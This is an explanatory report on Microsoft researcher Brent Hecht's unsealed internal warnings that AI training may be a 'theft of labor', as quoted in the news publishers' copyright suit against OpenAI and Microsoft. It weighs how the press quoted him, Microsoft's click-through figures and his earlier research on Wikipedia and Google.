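# Brent Hecht's internal warnings at Microsoft that AI training is a theft of labor

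## Who is Brent Hecht, and how did his words become public?

Brent Hecht is a computer scientist who leads a research team at Microsoft and holds an affiliate professorship at Northwestern University. On 17 September 2026, most of the redactions were removed from a brief in a copyright lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, revealing lines from documents Hecht had written inside Microsoft. He had called training AI models on other people's work perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history", and the 92-page brief opens by quoting him twice, as Constantin (2026) noted in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*. At the time, Microsoft was asking the same court to rule that such training is lawful.

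Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, on a large body of text or other material so that it learns to predict and produce such material. For a language model, the training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word or fragment with what the writer wrote, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct prediction more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The developer therefore needs a copy of every text used in training, and much of that text comes from scraping, which is copying web pages automatically and in bulk. Copyright law governs copying, so publishers can sue over these copies.

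### Hecht's career and position

Hecht came to the subject partly through geography. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists bachelor's degrees in computer science and geography from Macalester College in Minnesota (2005), a master's in geography from the University of California, Santa Barbara (2007) and a doctorate in computer science from Northwestern (2013). His dissertation was about user-generated content, meaning material that people other than professional publishers put online, and how software can mine it. That interest goes back to his first refereed paper, from 2007, on generating stories for tourists from Wikipedia.

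After his doctorate, Hecht spent three years as an assistant professor at the University of Minnesota, then returned to Northwestern in 2016. He had interned at Microsoft Research in 2010, and he joined Microsoft in 2019 as director of applied science in the Experiences and Devices division.

Sources differ slightly on his university post. Northwestern University's *Faculty Directory* lists him as an associate professor of computer science and of communication studies, without the word "affiliate". Microsoft's profile page, *Brent Hecht*, describes an affiliate post and places his regular associate professorship before his move to the company. His personal website also uses "affiliate", so Microsoft seems to be his main employer and Northwestern a secondary academic affiliation.

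"Applied science" at a software company is research aimed at products. According to Microsoft's profile of him, Hecht's team works on AI for productivity, including systems that support teamwork and privacy-protecting ways to fine-tune models (train a finished model further for a narrower purpose). He also co-leads a company-wide initiative on the future of work and helps measure how much AI tools add to productivity. Much of what he has published with Microsoft colleagues since 2019 fits this description, and a good deal of it concerns remote work.

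Hecht also has a role that bears directly on the lawsuit. His website says he is a scientific adviser within Microsoft on "data markets and data value estimation", which roughly means how a company might buy data and work out what it is worth. The same biography presents him as one of the first scholars to raise the alarm about AI systems that use data without consent or compensation. He published on this subject both before and after he joined Microsoft, so anyone there who had looked up his papers would have known roughly what he thought before the documents were unsealed.

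Press coverage tended to overstate his seniority. Koebler (2026), in *'Doom Loop'*, called him a Microsoft executive, and Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft Director Privately Admitted AI Was the "Largest Theft of Labor in Human History"*, counted him among "top AI executives". Constantin was more careful, pointing out that Hecht is a research scientist who neither sits on the board nor runs the company. "Partner", part of his title since 2023, can also mislead, because at Microsoft it means a senior grade of employee, not an owner. His position is senior, but Microsoft's description of it does not include choosing training data, negotiating licences with publishers or setting the company's legal position.

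### The lawsuit

The case began as several suits. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The Times alleged that the companies had trained ChatGPT and Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, on millions of its articles and drew on them to answer users' questions, according to Bruell's (2026) summary of the complaint in *Tech Companies’ Staff Knew Their AI Tools Posed ‘Existential Threat’ to Publishers*. Microsoft has an interest in the outcome both because it sells Copilot and because it is OpenAI's largest outside shareholder, as The Freelance notes in *The ‘largest theft of labor in human history’* (2026).

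Other news organisations followed the Times to court:

- the Daily News group, including the New York Daily News, one of the large newspapers that the investment firm Alden Global Capital owns;
- the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom;
- Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET, ZDNET, PCMag and Mashable;
- The Intercept, an investigative news site.

The Center for Investigative Reporting filed its suit in June 2024, shortly after Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said in a television interview that most content on the open web was in effect "freeware" for companies training models. *Microsoft's Suleyman on AI Scraping* describes both events.

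In April 2025 a federal judicial panel sent a dozen of these cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. This procedure, multidistrict litigation, puts similar federal suits before one judge until trial, but the plaintiffs remain separate parties. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing starts in OpenAI MDL Litigation before Judge Stein* divides the plaintiffs into a "News" group, made up of the Times and the other publishers, and a "Class" group of book authors. The brief that quotes Hecht comes from the news plaintiffs, and he is not a party to the case.

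Hardly anyone disputes that OpenAI copied news articles. The argument is over whether it needed permission, and that turns on fair use, the rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The Copyright Act gives judges four factors to weigh:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Under this heading courts also ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original.
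2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Facts are free for anyone to repeat, so a factual article generally gets less protection than a novel does.
3. How much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

A judge considers all four fair use factors together, without a formula, and a use can still be fair if one factor weighs against it. OpenAI and Microsoft say that training is fair use because the models learn from the works instead of reproducing them. The publishers call it unlicensed copying that produces competing products.

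### How internal documents reached the court

During discovery in an American civil suit, each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents and can question its people under oath in depositions. The news plaintiffs built their brief from emails, internal documents and testimony obtained this way, according to *Microsoftchef internt* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid that draws on The Washington Post. Hecht's remarks therefore reached the court through compelled disclosure rather than a leak or a public protest by him.

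Most of what companies hand over in discovery never becomes public. Courts usually let a company mark sensitive material as confidential. A party that quotes this material in a brief then files a complete version under seal, for the judge and the parties, and a public version with the confidential passages redacted, or blacked out. Koebler reports that the material in this brief had been sealed or redacted at the request of Microsoft and OpenAI.

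Colliander reports that Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the publishers, said the evidence shows the companies understood they were doing wrong, and pointed to their efforts to keep it hidden throughout the case as a sign of guilt. On its own, that secrecy is weak evidence that the people who wrote the documents thought they were breaking the law. Large companies ask courts to seal internal documents in almost every commercial lawsuit, including documents that are merely embarrassing or useful to a rival.

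Hecht's words appeared in a brief because the case had reached the summary judgment stage. On Friday 4 September 2026, the Times, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked Stein for summary judgment, as Axios reported in *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial. A judge can grant it when the two sides agree on the facts that matter to the outcome, or when the evidence allows only one reasonable conclusion about them.

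The Times asked Stein to hold the companies liable for unauthorised copying at every step in making their AI products. Microsoft asked for a ruling that training the model behind Copilot on books and news articles is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. At the time, Axios expected Stein to decide within months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027.

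A party that asks for summary judgment has to show the judge evidence for the facts it calls undisputed, and cannot just promise witnesses later. Briefs of this kind therefore quote heavily from the other side's files, usually with the sharpest quotations near the front. The publishers' lawyers searched years of Microsoft's and OpenAI's internal writing for sentences that would help their clients, and opened the brief with two of Hecht's.

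### The unsealing

The Freelance notes that the brief was already public in a more heavily redacted form before the fuller version appeared on Thursday 17 September. The earlier redactions had covered most of the damaging passages.

Jason Kint, chief executive of Digital Content Next, a trade association for digital publishers, spotted the new version. He posts about the AI copyright cases on social media, and his members' stake in the outcome helps explain why he follows them so closely. That stake does not affect the authenticity of the document, which anyone could by then download from the court record.

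News outlets reported the brief within hours. TheWrap published Katz (2026), *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*, just after 4 p.m. New York time. Constantin lists the Financial Times, The Washington Post, The New York Times and the technology site 404 Media among those that reported the brief the same day, and The Wall Street Journal did too, in Bruell's article. The legal news service Law360 covered it in *'Astonishing Theft'*. By the next morning, Moren (2026), in *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns*, had shared a longer account by Ashley Belanger of Ars Technica with readers of a blog about Apple.

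Most of these outlets had a stake in the dispute. The New York Times was reporting on its own lawsuit. Constantin, writing for The Next Web, told her readers that the people suing were the publication's "direct peers". On the other side, The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, and Axios discloses a licensing and technology agreement with the company. Outlets with opposing interests printed the same phrases from Hecht, which is decent evidence that they copied them correctly.

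The press reports were less reliable about who had said what. Wilkins attributed a remark about publishers facing an "existential threat" to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, while Katz attributed it to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Hecht's words, as quoted here, come from press reports of the brief, which itself gives only extracts from what he wrote, so they have been selected twice.

Some of the court record remains sealed. On 29 September Bloomberg Industry Group, which publishes legal and business news, asked to join the case solely to unseal the redacted parts of a new complaint proposed by the Times, along with its exhibits. The publishers did not object but Microsoft did, according to PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026).

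## What exactly did Hecht write?

Most of the headlines drew on four phrases from the brief: "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions", "largest theft of labor in human history", "a complete mockery of the idea of 'fair use'" and "a product that destroys its supply chain". Reporters mostly printed them as fragments, which do not show whether Hecht was predicting how other people would judge AI training, raising the possibility that a harsh description was true, or giving his own judgement.

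Suppose, for comparison, that a chemist at a food company writes that parents will soon consider one of its sweeteners a poison. That forecast could come true even if the sweetener is harmless, and the company might respond with a better label. If the chemist writes that the sweetener may be a poison, the company needs to run tests. If the chemist writes that it is a poison, a qualified employee has already reached a conclusion, and any manager who read the memo and kept selling the sweetener has to explain why. Someone who sees only the words "a poison" in a headline can't tell which of these claims the chemist made.

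### "An astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions"

Koebler prints the fullest version of this passage. Hecht wrote that "millions of people around the world will soon consider" it "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions" for large models to be "hoovering up" all their work. Hecht was predicting how the public would judge the practice. Koebler credits the sentence only to an internal Microsoft document, but Constantin, who took her quotations from the brief itself, names Hecht as the writer. The New York Times printed the same sentence and dated the document to 2023, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that reproduces several paragraphs of the newspaper's report.

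Many accounts left out the beginning of the sentence. Law360's summary describes a Microsoft director "calling it" an astonishing theft, and Wilkins wrote that executives had admitted that training AI models "required" one. *Microsoft Exec Warned AI Web Scraping Makes A Mockery Of Fair Use* (Harper, 2026) likewise says that a Microsoft document described the practice as such a theft. Koebler's opening paragraph says that an executive called it a theft, but he gives the complete sentence, including its forecast, several paragraphs later.

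Two outlets gave conflicting accounts of the same Washington Post report. TechSpot's *Microsoft exec says AI training might be the "largest labor theft in human history"* (2026) says Hecht "predicted" how people would see the models, and links to the Post report as its source. Colliander's Swedish summary of the report says Hecht himself called the practice an astonishing theft.

Hecht's sentence is a forecast. Koebler and the Times both print the start of it, including the words "will soon consider". The accounts that present it as a verdict quote only the last six words.

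Hecht was not a detached forecaster, though. Koebler also quotes a second sentence from the document, to the effect that "almost no one intended" what they had created to serve this purpose and that they are not "compensated for its use". A neutral analyst might list the same two grievances to explain the anger he expected. But Hecht stated them as facts, not as things the public would come to believe. He predicted the accusation and vouched for the facts behind it, and in this passage he left the word "theft" to the public. (Koebler joins the two sentences with "adding", so other text may have stood between them in the original.)

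The passage also covers more than the lawsuit does. Hecht was writing about millions of people and "all their work", which would include forum posts, hobby websites and photographs as well as journalism. The news plaintiffs own a small part of that material and, unlike most of the people Hecht was describing, produced it to sell.

### "Largest theft of labor in human history"

Constantin reports that this phrase comes from a second document, in which Hecht called the practice perhaps the largest such theft. The word "perhaps" is outside her quotation marks, as are "potentially" in Law360 and "could be" in TechSpot. Most likely, Hecht's sentence contained some qualification that each reporter paraphrased, but his exact word is uncertain.

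Other outlets printed the phrase without qualification. Engadget's headline was *Microsoft executive called OpenAI's web scraping the 'largest theft of labor'* (Dent, 2026), and TechRadar's was *Microsoft exec said AI scraping was ‘the largest theft of labor’* (Hale, 2026). The Next Web also left the qualification out of its headline for Constantin's careful article. The Freelance wrote that this simply "is the view of" Microsoft's director of applied science.

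The accounts also disagree about what the theft was:

| Account | What the phrase describes | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Constantin | AI training | "perhaps" |
| TechSpot | Generative AI | "could be" |
| The New York Times, as reproduced by Parekh | What OpenAI was doing | Employees "debated whether" |
| Dent (headline) | OpenAI's web scraping | None |
| Hale (headline) | AI scraping | None |
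| Wilkins | The AI buildout | None |
| The Freelance | Scraping words and images for training | None |

Some of this is loose phrasing, but the accusation depends on what Hecht was describing. If he meant what OpenAI was doing, he was criticising Microsoft's business partner, but if he meant AI training in general, he was also criticising Microsoft, which trains its own models.

The Times's version is the mildest, since a debate about whether something is a theft leaves the answer open. The newspaper is suing Microsoft and had good reason to print the strongest wording the documents would support, so its mild wording is decent evidence that the qualification is real. It is less clear why the Times wrote of "Microsoft employees" debating, when Constantin attributes the phrase to one document by one man. Colleagues may have argued over Hecht's remark, or the newspaper may have described a document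 that weighed both sides as a debate. The page summary attached to Harper's article widened the group further, to "Microsoft and OpenAI executives".

Hecht's meaning depends on where the qualification falls in the sentence. The phrase "perhaps the largest theft of labor in human history" casts doubt on the ranking, but not on whether a theft took place. If Hecht wrote something close to Constantin's version, he was calling AI training a theft and was unsure only about its size. In the versions from TechSpot and the Times, the doubt covers the whole description, including the word "theft". None of these accounts includes enough of the sentence to show which reading is right. But every account that reports the context closely qualifies the phrase, which rules out the flat statement in the headlines.

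### "A complete mockery of the idea of 'fair use'"

Here the lawyers' own prose is mixed in with Hecht's. Wilkins reproduces the sentence from the brief with its joins visible, and it comes apart as follows:

- "For Defendants to prevail on this defense" is the lawyers' wording.
- "would" is Hecht's.
- "the same Microsoft executive recognized" is the lawyers' wording again.
- "arguably" could belong to either, because the quotation marks in Wilkins's article do not pair up.
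- "make a complete mockery of the idea of 'fair use'" is Hecht's.

The lawyers therefore supplied the subject of the sentence. Hecht wrote that something would make a mockery of fair use, and they tell the judge that he was referring to a win for Microsoft and OpenAI. They may have summarised him fairly. But if he wrote the line before the Times sued in December 2023, he cannot have meant that lawsuit, though he could have meant the fair use argument in general. The lawyers also chose the verb "recognized", which presents his opinion as a fact he had accepted.

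"Arguably" is more likely to be Hecht's word than the lawyers', since lawyers seldom weaken a quotation that helps them. If it is his, he hedged this remark as well.

Other outlets gave their own versions of what would make a mockery of fair use. Parekh reports Hecht as writing that winning the case would do so, which follows the brief but attributes the lawyers' half of the sentence to him. TechSpot writes that winning "might require" the defendants to make a mockery of fair use, which changes a remark about the result of a ruling into one about what the companies would have to do to get it. The headline on Harper's article leaves out the ruling and names web scraping as what makes a mockery of fair use. The brief's sentence, as Wilkins prints it, supports only the claim that if this defence succeeds, the idea of fair use will look absurd.

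Hecht's quoted words do not go as far as Wilkins suggested. The news plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the internal statements "eviscerate" the fair use defence, and Wilkins added that Hecht "evidently agrees". But Hecht could have expected the courts to side with the AI companies and still have thought that the result would make nonsense of the rule. Similarly, people who complain that a tax loophole makes a mockery of the tax code often know that it is legal, and object for that reason.

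### "A product that destroys its supply chain"

A supply chain is the series of suppliers that a manufacturer depends on. In AI, the suppliers are the people and organisations whose writing and other work developers use for training. The phrase means that the finished product damages the livelihoods of the people whose work it was trained on.

Koebler gives the most context. In his extract, the document first warns that generative AI could "significantly disrupt the employment of the very people" whose data went into the model. After an ellipsis, it states that LLMs (large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) "are a product that destroys its supply chain". The ellipsis replaces an unknown amount of text. The warning about jobs is qualified with "could" and the supply chain claim is not, so the missing text may have contained either an argument for the stronger claim or a condition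 on it.

Authorship is less certain for this line than for the others. Koebler attributes it to Microsoft, "in a policy document", without naming Hecht. AV Club's *Microsoft execs admit AI news is unleashing a "doom loop" on journalism* (2026) attributes it to "an unnamed Microsoft exec". Harper and Parekh both name Hecht, but they introduce the quotation with the same words, "large AI models", which suggests that they took it from a common source, probably the Times report that Parekh reproduces in part. Their agreement should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

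Hecht is still the probable author. AV Club also left the writer of the "doom loop" document unnamed, but Bruell and Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Director Admitted in Internal Document*, both identify him as Hecht, so AV Club's omission of a name doesn't necessarily mean the author is unknown. The vocabulary also fits a remark that Koebler attributes to Hecht by name, that the models lack "ways of distributing economic value down the supply chain" and so threaten the people who create the content.

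If Hecht did write the document, Koebler's label "policy document" may mean a paper about public policy rather than a policy that Microsoft had adopted. According to Colliander, the company describes Hecht's comments as one employee's opinion.

Bruell quotes an unnamed Microsoft researcher who told colleagues that paying content creators was "in the best interest of my employer, of my country". The researcher is probably not Hecht, because Bruell named him in the paragraph just before.

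Of the four phrases, only this one was published as a plain assertion in the present tense, and only this one is purely about economics. Hecht could think that AI products ruin their suppliers without thinking that anyone had stolen anything, just as a supermarket can bankrupt the farms it buys from while paying every invoice. Some reporters nonetheless described this as theft. Koebler wrote that, according to Hecht, LLMs "steal" content, but the verb is Koebler's own and not part of what he quotes from Hecht. In Landymore's headline, AI is destroying the news media "by stealing its content", but the passage he quotes from the document does not mention stealing.

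### Who chose the quotations

The wording of the quotations is fairly reliable, because Microsoft holds the originals and could show the judge any misquotation. But the publishers' lawyers could pick the most damaging lines and decide how much of the surrounding argument to include, so the quotations may leave out important context. The lawyers did keep the words "will soon consider" in the "astonishing theft" sentence, while reporters cut them.

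Many of those reporters, including those at the Times and the Post, work for organisations with interests of their own. Colliander notes that The Wall Street Journal is pursuing a separate case against Perplexity, an AI search company. The Freelance is the newsletter of a branch of Britain's National Union of Journalists, whose members' articles are among those AI companies scrape.

These interests are a poor predictor of who quoted Hecht carefully. The Times had the most to gain from a verdict but reported a debate, while the union newsletter left out the qualifications. Limited headline space probably explains more of these omissions than bias does.

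Colliander reports a response from Microsoft and notes that OpenAI had not commented, but neither Colliander, TechSpot nor AV Club includes a comment from Hecht. He could clarify what he meant by the "mockery" of fair use, and whether his "perhaps" applied to the theft or only to its size. Microsoft could also answer these questions by publishing the documents in full.

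## What was happening inside Microsoft when he wrote it?

Press reports give a date for only one of Hecht's documents. The New York Times placed the "astonishing theft" document in 2023, the year Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine, but did not give a month. Neither Constantin nor TechSpot gives a date for the "largest theft" document or names anyone who received it.

The form of the documents is almost as unclear. Harper calls them "internal memos", while Koebler described the one about the supply chain as a policy document. The same sentence would put a senior manager on notice in a memo to a vice-president, but not in a draft paper for colleagues or in private notes. According to Colliander, a Microsoft spokesperson said that Hecht's comments were not a legal analysis and did not represent the company's position, which does not establish what form the documents took or who read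 them.

### The timeline

Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI for more than three years by the start of 2023. The table shows the internal statements alongside the two companies' main steps.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| 2020 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI writes that its models are very good with news text |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 |
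| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a further investment, reportedly of $10 billion |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches Bing Chat, a chatbot in its Bing search engine that runs on GPT-4 |
| February and June 2023 | Nick Turley of OpenAI writes about the effect on publishers (Harper's dates) |
| March 2023 | Microsoft announces Copilot for Word, Excel and its other office programs |
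| November 2023 | Microsoft renames Bing Chat "Copilot" |
| December 2023 | The New York Times sues both companies |
| 2023, month unknown | Hecht writes the "astonishing theft" document |
| Date unknown | Hecht writes the "largest theft" document |
| Date unknown | Someone at Microsoft, probably Hecht, writes the "doom loop" document |

The missing month matters because a manager who read Hecht's forecast in January 2023 could still have changed the plans for Bing Chat. By the last week of December, the chatbot had been running for more than ten months and the Times had sued, so the forecast would have been closer to a comment on what had already happened.

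Even a warning written in January 2023 would have come too late to affect which text OpenAI copied to train GPT-4, because the company had finished training the model the previous summer. A warning that year could still have influenced the training of later models, how Microsoft's products used news articles, or whether Microsoft paid for those articles.

### The "doom loop" document

In the document that describes Microsoft's business most bleakly, the writer blames the company's own conduct. "Our AI content strategy has started a 'doom loop'", the writer says, and expects it to hurt both Microsoft's models and "the entire web". The writer adds that it is highly unusual for a product to threaten "the economic foundations of its essential suppliers", and that "we have created" this situation for "our LLM business". AV Club and Landymore both print the passage, with nearly identical wording.

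A doom loop is a decline that feeds itself. The quoted sentences give the cause and the two victims but leave out most of the steps between them. The reasoning was probably something like this:

1. Microsoft uses material from publishers and other websites to train its models and to answer users' questions.
2. Users get what they need from the answer, so fewer of them visit the websites.
3. The websites lose income from advertising and subscriptions, and produce less.
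4. The models then have less new and reliable material to learn from or consult, and their answers get worse.

Harper similarly describes the danger as AI driving its own training sources out of the market. But the four steps make a loop only if the damage in step 4 leads back to step 2. If chatbots got noticeably worse, some users might return to the websites, which would slow the decline. The loop continues only if people keep using the chatbot anyway, perhaps because the websites have deteriorated even faster. The published extract doesn't include an argument that they would.

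The writer states as fact that the loop "has started" and that Microsoft created it, but describes the harm to the models and the web as still to come. Nothing in the extract suggests that Microsoft had already measured a decline in its models from a lack of fresh material.

Unlike the "largest theft" remark, though, the passage clearly criticizes Microsoft, because the writer says "our" strategy and "our" models. The criticism is also commercial. The company's own product would suffer, which would concern even a manager who didn't care whether journalists were treated fairly.

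Hecht probably wrote this document, as Bruell and Landymore report, but his authorship is less certain than for the two "theft" documents. Constantin, who worked from the brief, names Hecht as the writer of those two but calls this one only a Microsoft document. This could be because the brief does not name the author beside the quotation and Bruell identified him some other way, such as from the lawyers' references to exhibits. Landymore's article came two days after Bruell's and may have relied on it, so the two may not be independent evidence.

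### Microsoft's click-through figures

Microsoft had data on the second step of this loop. A click-through rate is the share of times a link is shown that a user follows it. Microsoft compared the rate for links in ordinary Bing search results with the rate for links in Bing Chat, one web domain at a time, according to Rijo (2026), in *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%*. The brief gives a range for each group of publishers:

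| Publisher | How much lower the rate was in Bing Chat than in Bing search |
|---|---|
| The New York Times | 87–93% |
| Daily News group | 83–91% |
| Ziff Davis | 51–94% |

If users clicked a Times link 10 of every 100 times Bing search showed it, a rate 90% lower would mean they clicked it once in every 100 times Bing Chat showed it.

The 94% gap in the headlines is the top of the range for Ziff Davis, whose sites mostly cover technology and games. At another Ziff Davis site the gap was 51%. The Times and the Daily News group had narrower ranges, so a gap of 80% to 95% is a fairer summary for newspapers.

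AV Club reported the comparison differently, writing that click-through rates on Times articles had "dropped 83-93%" since Microsoft's AI news summaries became widespread. This seems wrong in two ways. The range appears to combine the lowest figure for the Daily News group with the highest for the Times, and Microsoft was comparing two products, not one product before and after a change. *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer* (Southern, 2026) also describes the data as lower rates in Bing Chat than in search.

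How many of its visitors from Bing a publisher loses depends on how many users switch to the chatbot, where the click-through rate is 90% lower. If nothing else changes, the publisher loses about 4.5% of those visitors when one Bing user in twenty switches, and 90% when everyone does.

Some people who use a chatbot would not otherwise have searched at all. Rijo reports a Microsoft survey in which 37.2% of Copilot respondents would otherwise have used conventional web search. The effect of this can be estimated roughly with the invented rates above:

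- Of 100 Copilot users, about 37 would otherwise have searched the web. If each had seen one link and followed it 10% of the time, the publisher would have received 3.7 visits.
- With Copilot, all 100 see one link each and follow it 1% of the time, which gives the publisher 1 visit.
- The publisher therefore loses 2.7 of 3.7 visits, or about 73%.

That is still a severe loss, but smaller than the raw comparison suggests. The estimate assumes that every user asks one question and sees one link. In practice, a chatbot may show more or fewer links than a search page, and people may ask it questions that a single sentence can answer, in which case they would have clicked less anyway.

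Microsoft had no motive to exaggerate these numbers, which makes them better evidence than a publisher's estimate. The name "Bing Chat" suggests they date from between February and November 2023, before Microsoft changed it, but people may have kept using the old name. Constantin presents them as the figures behind the "doom loop", but the brief's lawyers gathered material from many files, and her account doesn't establish that the "doom loop" document's author had seen these figures.

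In its own filings, Microsoft emphasised a different measurement. It told the judge that 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot conversations, about 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*. Both sets of figures can be right because they measure different things. If a chatbot summarises an article in entirely new words, Microsoft's test won't detect copying, but the reader may still have no reason to open the article.

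### What Turley, Brockman and Nadella said

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made the same point about links much more bluntly. According to Harper, his remarks come from two messages. In the first, from February 2023, Turley wrote that users "won't click" on source links however prominently the product shows them, and that AI products are "largely substitutive, period", meaning people use them instead of the publishers' sites. In the second, from June, he called AI an "existential threat" to publishers because it would become "more and more substitutive" as it improved.

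This account has two problems. Southern attributes "won't click" to an OpenAI engineer, an odd description of the man in charge of the product. Wilkins prints the two "substitutive" phrases as one continuous quotation, joined by a bracketed "and". Either Harper assigned one of them to the wrong month, or the publishers' lawyers joined sentences from separate messages. The year, 2023, is more reliable than the months.

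If the February date is right, the remark about links was a prediction, because ChatGPT could not yet search the web and Microsoft launched Bing Chat that month. Microsoft's click-through data later confirmed the prediction for its own chatbot, although some users did click.

In an older message, from 2020, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company's models were especially good at predicting the text of news articles and very good at almost every task involving news, according to Colliander. The message does not concern harm to publishers. Brockman must have meant a model earlier than ChatGPT, which did not exist for another two years, although TechSpot describes the message as an admission about ChatGPT.

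Brockman's message, as Colliander relays it, shows that OpenAI knew its models handled journalism well, but it doesn't make clear why they did. A model can accurately predict the next words of an article because it has memorised that article or because it has learned how reporters usually write. The publishers would like to prove memorisation, but the message is consistent with either explanation.

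Turley and Brockman worked for OpenAI. Law360 says that Microsoft and OpenAI employees acknowledged "for years" that AI tools would probably replace publishers, which makes it sound as if they were discussing this with each other. No account of the brief reports that Hecht saw Turley's or Brockman's messages, or that they saw his documents. If the three men reached similar conclusions separately, those conclusions are more credible, but that isn't evidence that more people inside Microsoft knew about Hecht's warning.

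The brief also quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. He testified under oath that chatbots had "substituted" giving people information on the AI platform for "needing to go to the underlying source", as Landymore quotes him. According to Rijo, Nadella also said that anyone who wants to use paywalled material should license it.

Landymore writes that Nadella and other Microsoft figures admitted to "basically stealing content", but Nadella's quoted words contain no such admission. He described a change in how people find information, and someone who believes training is lawful could describe it the same way.

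Nadella's remark about paywalls is harder for Microsoft to explain, because the company has asked the court to rule that it may train on news articles without permission. If "use" includes training, Nadella thinks companies should pay for something Microsoft's lawyers say is free. Microsoft's answer, according to Colliander, is that the testimony dealt with overarching principles and is fully consistent with its position in the case. That could be true if Nadella was describing good business practice rather than a legal duty, or was thinking of chatbots that display paywalled articles. Even if he meant that companies have a legal duty to pay for training on paywalled articles, he conceded much less than Hecht did, because Hecht was concerned with the work of millions of people, and most of what they put online has no paywall.

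### What Microsoft said and paid in public

Microsoft was more optimistic about the web in public. In March 2023 Yusuf Mehdi, one of its senior marketing executives, wrote on a company blog that Microsoft wanted the new Bing to send more traffic to publishers and was exploring ways to share advertising revenue with them. The click-through data suggests that publishers would get less traffic. But Mehdi was describing a goal, and a chatbot that attracted enough new users to Bing could in principle have increased total traffic even with a much lower click-through rate per link.

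Suleyman's "freeware" remark in June 2024 was further from Hecht's view, since it treated publication on the open web as something close to permission.

A year later, at its 2025 developer conference, Microsoft introduced NLWeb, an open project that lets a website build a chatbot to help visitors find its content, as Axios reported in *AI leaves web in the lurch* (2025). A newspaper with such a chatbot keeps readers on its own pages, where it can show them advertisements or sell them subscriptions. That helps with the "doom loop" only if readers come to the site in the first place.

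Microsoft has also paid some publishers. In October 2024 it introduced Copilot Daily, a spoken news summary, and said it would pay the organisations whose reporting it used, including Reuters, the Financial Times and the German publisher Axel Springer. In February 2026 it launched the Publisher Content Marketplace, where publishers set the terms on which AI products can use their articles and earn money based on how much they are used. The Associated Press, Condé Nast and Vox Media were among those that helped design it. Rijo cites David Buttle of Spur, a coalition of publishers that promotes licensing, who counts Microsoft among seven AI companies that have signed such deals.

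These arrangements mostly pay for material that a chatbot consults while answering a question. Payment for training is rarer, though in November 2024 Bloomberg identified Microsoft as the company that had licensed nonfiction books from HarperCollins to train AI, with the authors' consent. The marketplace therefore addresses the loss of readers more directly than the "theft of labor". It pays organisations that own a catalogue, so someone who spent ten years answering questions on a programming forum has nothing to list there.

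None of the accounts of the brief links Hecht's warnings to these payments, though a link is plausible because he advises Microsoft on data markets and on estimating the value of data. According to Bruell, another researcher at the company also argued for paying creators, so Hecht was not the only possible influence. Microsoft also had outside reasons to start paying. OpenAI had signed agreements with The Associated Press and Axel Springer in 2023, and the Times had been suing Microsoft for nine months by the time Copilot Daily appeared.

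## What had his research measured about the value of people's data?

In 2017, six years before he wrote the "astonishing theft" document, Hecht published his first measurement of what a technology company gains from unpaid contributors. He published three more studies by 2022. All four study volunteers who write for Wikipedia or moderate discussions on Reddit, not journalists, whose employers are the ones suing. Hecht joined Microsoft in 2019, about halfway through this work, but every paper lists his affiliation as Northwestern. His name never comes first, which in computer science usually means a junior colleague did most of the hands-on work, so the papers are evidence of his research group's views as well as his own.

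### Clicks: what Google gains from Wikipedia

To find out how much Google depends on Wikipedia, McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, hid the encyclopedia from people who were using the search engine. They recruited 22 people at a university, mostly science, engineering and medical students, who installed a browser extension and kept it for two to three weeks. The participants knew that it logged their searches, but not that it altered the results. For each search session, the extension chose one of three settings at random:

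- leave Google's results alone, apart from a delay of 0.3 seconds to match the other settings;
- remove the boxes of facts and summaries that Google had taken, or might have taken, from Wikipedia;
- remove those boxes and every link to Wikipedia as well.

When participants could see the Wikipedia links that Google had returned, they clicked something on 26.1% of the results pages. When the extension hid those links, that share fell by nearly half, to 14.0%.

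The size of this effect is very uncertain, because only 22 people made the thousand or so searches behind it and some people click much more than others. When the authors accounted for differences between participants, the estimated effect shrank by about half on the scale their model uses, and the p-value rose to 0.065. A gap at least this large would therefore appear about 6.5% of the time even if hiding the links made no difference. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

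The experiment measures value in clicks, which search companies treat as a sign that users have found something useful. The result represents what Google would lose if Wikipedia suddenly disappeared. If Wikipedia had never existed, other people would probably have written about many of the same topics, and Google would have linked to their pages instead.

Wikipedia depended on Google too. Of the 298 visits to Wikipedia that the extension recorded, 84.5% came through Google, counting further pages people read soon after they arrived. Wikipedia needed those visitors because some became editors and banners on its pages brought in almost 60% of its revenue at the time.

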